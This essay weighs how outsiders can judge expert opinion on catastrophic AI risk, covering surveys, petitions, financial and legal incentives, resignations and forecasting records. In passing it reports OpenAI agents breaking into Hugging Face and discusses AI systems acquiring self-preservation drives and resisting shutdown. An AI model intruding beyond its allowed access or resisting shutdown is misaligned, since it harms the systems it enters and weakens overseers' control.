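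The team invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint server and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The team offered no payment, expects some self-selection, and advises readers to interpret the results cautiously. Other recent surveys have similar problems. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which had a response rate of 8%. About 41% of those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and another 21% were simply positive.

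*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It was asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 5% and 10%.

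The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%.

The panel's numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2023. The panel's definition of catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is less severe than extinction, but it leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control. The panel's results also depend on which experts the institute chose. Still, in both the panel and the 2023 survey, the typical expert considers an AI catastrophe unlikely but far from impossible.

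None of these surveys shows what share of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind agrees with *Pacing the Frontier*. About 77% of respondents in the London survey worked at universities or research organisations. A survey of the field and a petition within a few companies cover different people, so their results can be very different without either being misleading.

### A self-selected audience

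People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can have very different views from researchers in general. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the dangers of superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event.

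Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate of the risk was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5%. Anyone who treated the audience as a sample of informed opinion would have overestimated the researchers' figure by a factor of about ten. The audience's median rose to the 60–80% range after the talk, but most of the difference from the researchers existed beforehand.

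Factors other than selection may also have contributed. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Most of the audience came from outside academia, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers.

A second question allows a cleaner comparison because it used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. If selection alone explained the difference from the voters, people who agreed would need to be about six times as likely as others to come and answer. To explain the difference from the undergraduates, they would need to be about twenty times as likely.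 These ratios are much larger than the factor of three in the pessimistic calculation for AI Impacts, which makes sense because an event with "Everyone Dies" in its subject attracts a more self-selected audience than an email about the future of AI progress.

People who had heard little about AI risk arrived with roughly the same views as those who knew a lot about it, so familiarity with the topic did not explain the high estimates. An audience can therefore be unrepresentative even if most of its members are not activists or specialists.

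Petition signatories are a more strongly selected group than the audience of a talk. Sceptics can attend a talk and record their disagreement in a poll, but a petition records only agreement.

### Statements that reject the extinction claim

Researchers who disagree have published lists of their own. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for IT, released an open letter stating that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". More than 1,370 people signed it (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*). Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders had supported the Center for AI Safety's statement two months earlier. Someone who only counted names might conclude that the sceptics were the larger group.

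However, the two organisations had approached different people. The BCS signatories were mostly based in the UK and included company founders and chief executives as well as academics. Besides making a claim about extinction, the letter called for Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs, and BCS wanted licensed professionals to build AI systems. A signatory may have cared mainly about those standards, just as many signatories of the pause letter cared mainly about regulation.

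Rival lists show that the field is not unanimous. We can tell from their lengths which side is larger only if both organisers approached the same people with the same effort, and both sides were equally willing to sign. Suppose 200 members of a department sign a warning and 50 sign a reply that dismisses it. If supporters of both texts are equally likely to sign, four times as many people agree with the warning as with the reply. But people who think a danger is imaginary may see little reason to sign anything about it. If they are only a quarter as likely to sign, the two camps are the same size.

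It also helps to check whether the same names appear on both the open-weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI signed the first, which argues against restrictions, and endorsed the second, which argues for the ability to slow down. At least one company therefore saw no contradiction between two campaigns that could look opposed.

Individual statements are even less representative than lists, because the most extreme views attract the most attention. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that neither view is typical. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and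 extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36% can have ruled out the bad ones. 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and most of these relative optimists have probably never signed a statement on either side.

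## Do employers, funders and colleagues influence who endorses what?

People sometimes sign a statement, or avoid signing it, for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. Suppose that, with nothing at stake, an employee would sign a warning about AI with probability 0.6 if she is seriously worried and 0.2 if she isn't. Her signature then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If her boss likes the warning, and this multiplies her odds of signing by six whatever she believes, the probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.6 and the ratio falls to 1.5. If her boss dislikes it and her odds are divided by six, the ratio rises to 5.

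| Her interest | Signs if worried | Signs if not worried | Chance she is worried if she signs | Chance she is worried if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Favours signing | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Favours silence | 20% | 4% | 83% | 45% |

A motive to endorse makes an endorsement less informative and a refusal more informative. A motive to stay silent has the opposite effect. This assumes the motive affects worried and unworried people alike, which isn't always true.

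### Pay and contracts

Financial incentives at an AI company mostly discourage employees from warning about AI risk. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) put the hoped-for valuations at close to $2 trillion for Anthropic and more than $1 trillion for OpenAI. Employees who own shares or options could lose a lot of money if a warning led to strict regulation.

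Contracts can have the same effect. When a group of OpenAI whistleblowers went public in 2024, their specific allegations were thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that agreements they had signed as a condition of their jobs may have forbidden them from saying more. OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous terms. Until then, outsiders could infer very little from its staff's silence.

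The law sometimes gives companies a reason to acknowledge AI risk. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about the risks, and Nolan notes that these could include existential ones. Lawyers would probably want such a passage whether or not the managers believed it, so it would be very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Who was behind *Pacing the Frontier*?

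An employer's strategy can favour endorsement, and the July 2026 statement is the clearest case. Its website presents it as a statement from employees, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes their comments as made "in a personal capacity". But Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode, which calls itself a small advocacy team, campaigns for AI laws.

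Two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, then endorsed the request. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and Anthropic as saying that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. The request also fitted OpenAI's existing aims. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI recommends a durable US framework and says it wants countries to develop compatible safety rules.

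This makes an employee's signature harder to interpret in one respect, because agreeing with the statement also meant agreeing with the boss. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, began his explanation with the company's position that humans should remain in control of AI development, and added "I strongly agree". He may well be sincere, and he also asked for more transparency about how companies train and use their most advanced systems, which his own employer would have to provide.

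On the other hand, company approval may have freed worried employees to sign. Suppose fear of their employer had kept the probability of signing at 0.2 for worried employees and 0.04 for the rest, and approval raised these to 0.6 and 0.05. Worried employees would then be 12 times as likely to sign as the others, up from 5 times. So whether company approval makes a signature weaker evidence of worry depends on which group it mostly led to sign.

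There is some evidence against strong pressure to sign. Only about one in ten of Anthropic's staff signed, although its chief executive did. Some signatories also openly expressed doubts, which people who sign mainly to please someone don't usually do. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

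The timing is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Of the 1,386 signatures on the list by mid-September, 1,134 (82%) were there on the first day, so most signatories can't have been reacting to weeks of public approval from their employers. They may still have known that their managers supported the text. Nearly a quarter of the first-day entries on *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous. Those people gained no public credit, but some may have withheld their names because they feared disapproval.

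Signatories at Meta had less protection. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that, on the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A junior Meta researcher who signed was publicly departing from Zuckerberg's view, so other things being equal, their signature is stronger evidence than one from Anthropic. But Meta's chief scientist signed too, so signing was not an act of great defiance.

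Employees sometimes sign against their employer's immediate interests. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an appeal from earlier in 2026, in which nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The appeal concerns military use rather than extinction, but it makes it less plausible that AI staff sign only what management likes.

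### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics offer two commercial explanations for AI companies' warnings. One is that the warnings advertise the product, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very capable. The other is that established companies want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people have accused his company of hype and regulatory capture. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky made a related objection to the July signatories, saying that "it is their company" and that they "could just stop".

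The usual reply is that the signatories asked for limits on their own work, since the tools they requested would apply first to the most advanced systems, which their employers build. Sinofsky's objection also has an answer in the statement, which says that each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thinks agreement among such bitter rivals deserves attention.

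The reply is only a partial defence, though. Slower progress at the frontier could suit the companies already there by giving newcomers less chance to overtake them. The July text also requests only the means of slowing down, and asking for a limit that may never apply requires little sacrifice.

The content of the warnings is better evidence against the advertising explanation. An advertisement, especially one aimed at banks and governments, would emphasise how powerful the system is and leave out that its makers can't control it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

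Admitting to dangerous capabilities can also cost a company sales. In the two months before the July statement, the US government restricted several advanced models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

The companies' actions are more ambiguous than their words. OpenAI took the expensive step of pausing parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. This could mean that OpenAI is worried but feels unable to stop, or that it isn't very worried.

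The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as TIME reported. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that AI chief executives have spoken in existential terms for about a decade. They therefore started before most of their companies' products existed, although the companies were already competing for investors and staff.

Even if the marketing explanation were entirely right, it would show only that the companies' warnings are no evidence either way about whether AI is safe. The explanation also applies better to statements by companies and famous executives than to those by an anonymous engineer, who has no brand to promote.

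### The antitrust suit

Public support for slowing down brought a new legal risk in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development that would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

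The subscribers do not object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), so they are not complaining about the July request to the US government. They also do not dispute that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who has his own reasons to sound alarmed, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control safety. By early October no court had certified the case as a class action, according to Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and the allegations were still unproven.

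Whatever happens in court, company lawyers now have a reason to discourage executives from praising one another's proposals. An executive who praises one anyway is taking a legal risk, so the praise should count as somewhat stronger evidence than it did in July, and silence as weaker evidence.

### Grants, jobs and colleagues

Researchers outside the companies also depend on funders. A foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk will mostly support people who take the risk seriously, which gives applicants a reason to endorse warnings. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It has also funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, and AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of researchers. The Future of Life Institute has organised several statements, including the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence,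 and also makes research grants. A researcher who hopes for a grant from an organisation may find it awkward to turn down its invitation to sign a statement.

These links show that a motive exists, but not that anyone signed because of it. Many grantees were worried about AI long before they applied for funding. The money did not change their opinion, but it helps them work on the subject full time and reach an audience, so outsiders hear from more worried researchers than they otherwise would.

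Commercial money often favours the conclusion that AI risk is low. Yann LeCun, who considers the risk effectively zero, spent more than a decade at Meta and then left to start his own AI company, though his view may be as sincere as any safety researcher's. Technology companies also pay for university research and doctoral fellowships, and researchers who depend on this support have a reason not to call for strict regulation of the companies' products. The pressure varies between companies, and being worried about AI risk is unlikely to hurt a researcher who wants to join Anthropic.

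The same test applies to safety grantees and sceptical company scientists: would this person probably have taken the same position if the money had favoured the other one? If an outsider cuts the likelihood ratio for a grantee's warning from 3 to 1.5, and a company scientist has an equal financial interest, they should move the ratio for the scientist's reassurance from 1/3 to 1/1.5. Together, the two statements then cancel out (1.5 × 1/1.5 = 1). It would be a mistake to discount the grantee for depending on a foundation while treating the company scientist as neutral, or the reverse.

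Hiring and promotion are harder to observe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior people know more, or also because companies whose founders worry about AI hire and promote people who share the worry. A company run by sceptics may likewise favour other sceptics.

Researchers who want their colleagues' approval have a reason to stay silent if those colleagues regard talk of extinction as science fiction, and to sign if they work among safety researchers. An endorsement is therefore most informative when it is unpopular where the endorser works.

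### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on AI training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that his stock options would have vested two months later.

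Acts that require sacrifice are stronger evidence of what people believe, because people who don't mean them rarely perform them. Suppose that 2% of employees who think their company is endangering humanity would give up their equity and resign publicly, compared with 0.05% of everyone else, who might do it out of anger or for attention. Resigning then has a likelihood ratio of 40, which would raise an outsider's confidence that the employee holds this belief from 50% to about 98%. Staying has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so it is almost no evidence that the employee doesn't hold it. Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

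Coxon's resignation also brought him attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts, and some people would pay a good deal for that audience. But attention is a poor explanation for leaving two months before a large payment, since he could have waited for the payment and then posted. The equity he lost still does not make his forecast more accurate.

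Resignations are much weaker evidence of how many employees are worried. If 5% of the staff at a company of 5,000 are alarmed and 2% of those resign publicly, there will be five public resignations. There would also be five if everyone were alarmed and only one in a thousand resigned publicly. This count leaves out people who leave quietly and those who stay because they hope to make the company safer.

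The sample is also skewed toward people who think the danger is large. An employee who decides that it is small can keep working, and no newspaper will report it. The closest opposite case would be a safety researcher who gave up a grant and a career after concluding that the risk was negligible. That researcher's view would deserve the same extra weight as Coxon's, but would probably get much less attention.

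## Which researchers are experts on catastrophic AI risk?

Coxon's sacrifice suggests that he is sincere, but an outsider also needs to know whose judgement is likely to be good. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who can't judge a subject directly could reasonably trust one specialist over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

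### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Novices have trouble using arguments to identify experts because many of the steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, so only specialists can check them. Most people can't check whether training can teach a model to hide its aims, for example, though they can check whether a company has published a safety plan. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from watching a debate. An expert who answers every point when the other answers none probably knows more, unless she is just a polished speaker.

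Debates about AI risk are rarely so one-sided. In 2022, teams of forecasters summarised their discussions of whether AI could cause a catastrophe or wipe out humanity. Hadshar lists six main points of dispute, and the teams had arguments on both sides of five of them. For example, sceptics noted that millions of people live in remote places and would take a lot of resources to kill, while others thought an AI system might only have to succeed once.

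Agreement among experts helps an outsider only to the extent that the experts formed their opinions independently. Credentials, in Goldman's account, work because an authority certifies that someone has mastered the methods and facts that a field considers fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning does this for machine learning, but researchers have no agreed body of facts about AI catastrophes. A safety fellowship and a sceptical computer science department could appraise the same person very differently, and the outsider would then have to choose which to trust.

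Evidence about experts' interests is most useful when only one side has a stake. Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, both sides have something to gain. Goldman also warns that novices will struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to attract funding. Both safety research and the rest of machine learning could have this bias.

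Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. He gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only astronomers can predict it now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether they were right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't, even if an outsider can't tell what it is.

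Forecasts of human extinction are almost impossible to check in this way. Nobody would be around to score them after an extinction, and many years without one would tell us very little about which forecasts were better. Suppose one expert puts the risk over the next 75 years at 10% and another puts it at 0.5%, both spread evenly. The first expert would give about a 98.6% chance of no extinction in the next ten years, and the second about 99.9%, so ten years without extinction would favor the second expert by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. An outsider therefore has to judge experts by their answers to related questions.

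### Dividing up the question

An estimate of AI risk combines several judgements, and few people are good at all of them. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke down the risk from AI systems that plan and pursue goals. He gave a 65% chance that building them will become possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that there will then be strong incentives to build and use them. He gave a 40% chance that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some systems will seek power with very damaging results. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%.

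If a safety researcher convinced Carlsmith that the 40% should be 80%, his overall estimate would double. But the same researcher may have no special insight into the incentives.

Machine learning researchers have shown that they understand a good deal about how models work by building working systems. But they mostly know about existing models, and a catastrophe would probably involve future ones.

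It is much less clear who can predict how institutions will respond. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises a survey of forecasts for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, but underestimated AI revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, predicted that machines would make radiologists obsolete. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The ledger is anonymous and covers only eleven high-profile predictions, so its overall score means little. Hinton's prediction is still a good example, because he understood image recognition as well as anyone and was wrong about whether hospitals would need radiologists.

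Nobody has a record of forecasting events as rare as human extinction. People also struggle to express such small probabilities. In a public survey connected with the 2022 discussions, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An institute staff member replied that specialists and practised forecasters were probably less affected, but the institute had not tested this.

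### Builders and safety specialists

Building AI doesn't necessarily make a researcher an expert on its dangers, because finding out how a system could fail is a different skill from making it work. Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, points out that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Builders do have advantages, since they see models before the public does and are often the first to notice when one misbehaves.

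Others think that only specialists in AI safety qualify. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and arguments in a field and what its leading figures think of them. An expert in the strong sense also has many true beliefs about the subject itself. Safety researchers are clearly experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense. Whether they are experts in the strong sense depends on whether they are right about the danger, which is what the outsider wanted to find out. They are also partly self-selected, since few people would devote a career to a danger they considered imaginary.

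Severin Field's survey provides some evidence on how much the two groups know about each other's subjects. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could always turn it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

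These clusters are tendencies, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Respondents who knew fewer safety concepts were less concerned. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on) was weakly negatively correlated with the belief that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

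At least 37% of the experts in Field's paper had heard of instrumental convergence. The abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had, but in the results 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. The 37% is a minimum because the other 63% includes experts who had only heard of the concept as well as those who had never heard of it.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Familiarity and concern would also be correlated whether or not the field was sound. Knowing the vocabulary of epidemiology probably goes with more worry about pandemics, just as knowing the vocabulary of homeopathy probably goes with more faith in it.

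Field randomly assigned survey respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of the readings. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, we might expect the warnings to have had more effect, but a reading that takes less than five minutes is a weak test. Teaching a full course to students who had not chosen it would be a much better test.

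Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimisation", a textbook term for fitting a model to its training data, though most of them presumably do this. And 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, though far fewer knew the name of the argument for this.

The safety researchers may also account for part of the pattern. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The average ratings Field reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. Suppose 20 respondents knew scalable oversight well and three of them (15%) thought we could always turn AI off. If seven of the 20 were safety researchers who all disagreed, the share among the other 13 would be 23%. This is still below 41%,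 but the gap is smaller and depends on three people.

### The 2022 tournament

Job titles and vocabulary aren't enough to identify the experts, so forecasting records are worth examining. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, mostly on politics and economics.

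The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Hadshar notes that despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

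*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments. Some participants later blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback.

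Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

### How the forecasts turned out

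By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares with the forecasts. AI had improved faster than either group expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
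|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four questions, but the questions are far from independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong on all of them. A ratio of between 2 and 4 in the specialists' favour, as for a single question, is therefore safer than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that we would get by multiplying the ratios between the columns.

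Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists did worse than superforecasters on green technology. For instance, specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Some of the AI specialists' advantage may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology among people who work on it.

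More recent forecasts have also tended to be too low. The institute's regular panel, LEAP, includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, about the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, followed in November 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because many people who gave low forecasts were thinking of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award.

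In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The research organisation METR tracks this, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

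The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap shrank by about half. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. At least on questions about progress, nine months of news seem to have narrowed the gap between these groups more than four months of argument did in 2022.

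AI company leaders may have the best recent record of predicting how fast AI will progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders, who warned of imminent superintelligence, expected. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

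Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, although he also says his own forecasts were too slow. If he is right, someone who ignored the company leaders because of their financial interests would have made worse forecasts. The leaders had a motive to exaggerate, but they also knew what their companies were about to release.

### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to catastrophe?

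In the 2022 tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends, so the scores may not have separated skilled forecasters from lucky ones. But the result gives an outsider no reason to prefer the worried participants or the unworried ones.

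To estimate how much the superforecasters' error about speed affects their view of extinction, we can use a second forecast that participants made after the tournament. Hadshar reports that this forecast assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Even if both groups were certain of AGI by 2070, the specialists' estimate would be six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist, and benchmark scores don't show who is right about that.

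AI forecasters have a similar problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how this skill declines on less ordinary ones. If an outsider asked such a system for the probability of an AI catastrophe, its excellent record on elections would be weak evidence that the answer was accurate.

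### Should people defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky?

A 2022 forum debate shows how hard it is to judge even one person by their track record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop the arguments for AI risk, had begun to write that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

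Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that needed little computing power and would quickly improve itself and transform the world. AI companies have since relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as more rigorous than they were.

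Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and wrote that a fuller review would give a better impression. They show that Yudkowsky can be confidently wrong, but because they were chosen for being failures, they don't show how often he is. To know that, we would need a list of all his predictions, including the ones that came true, and similar lists for the people we might trust instead.

Critics also objected that researchers who rarely make bold claims have few embarrassing ones to find. One argued that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, a task at which Yudkowsky has done very well. Garfinkel replied that unusually original thinkers aren't necessarily good at assigning probabilities. He thought that by 2022 people in the field already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the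 risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he should have either defended his overall claim about deference properly or dropped it, because he had not weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He also wrote that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and that one of them, about a mathematical argument for how advanced AI would behave, might not belong on the list. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that being the first to take an idea seriously does not make someone the best judge of whether it is true.

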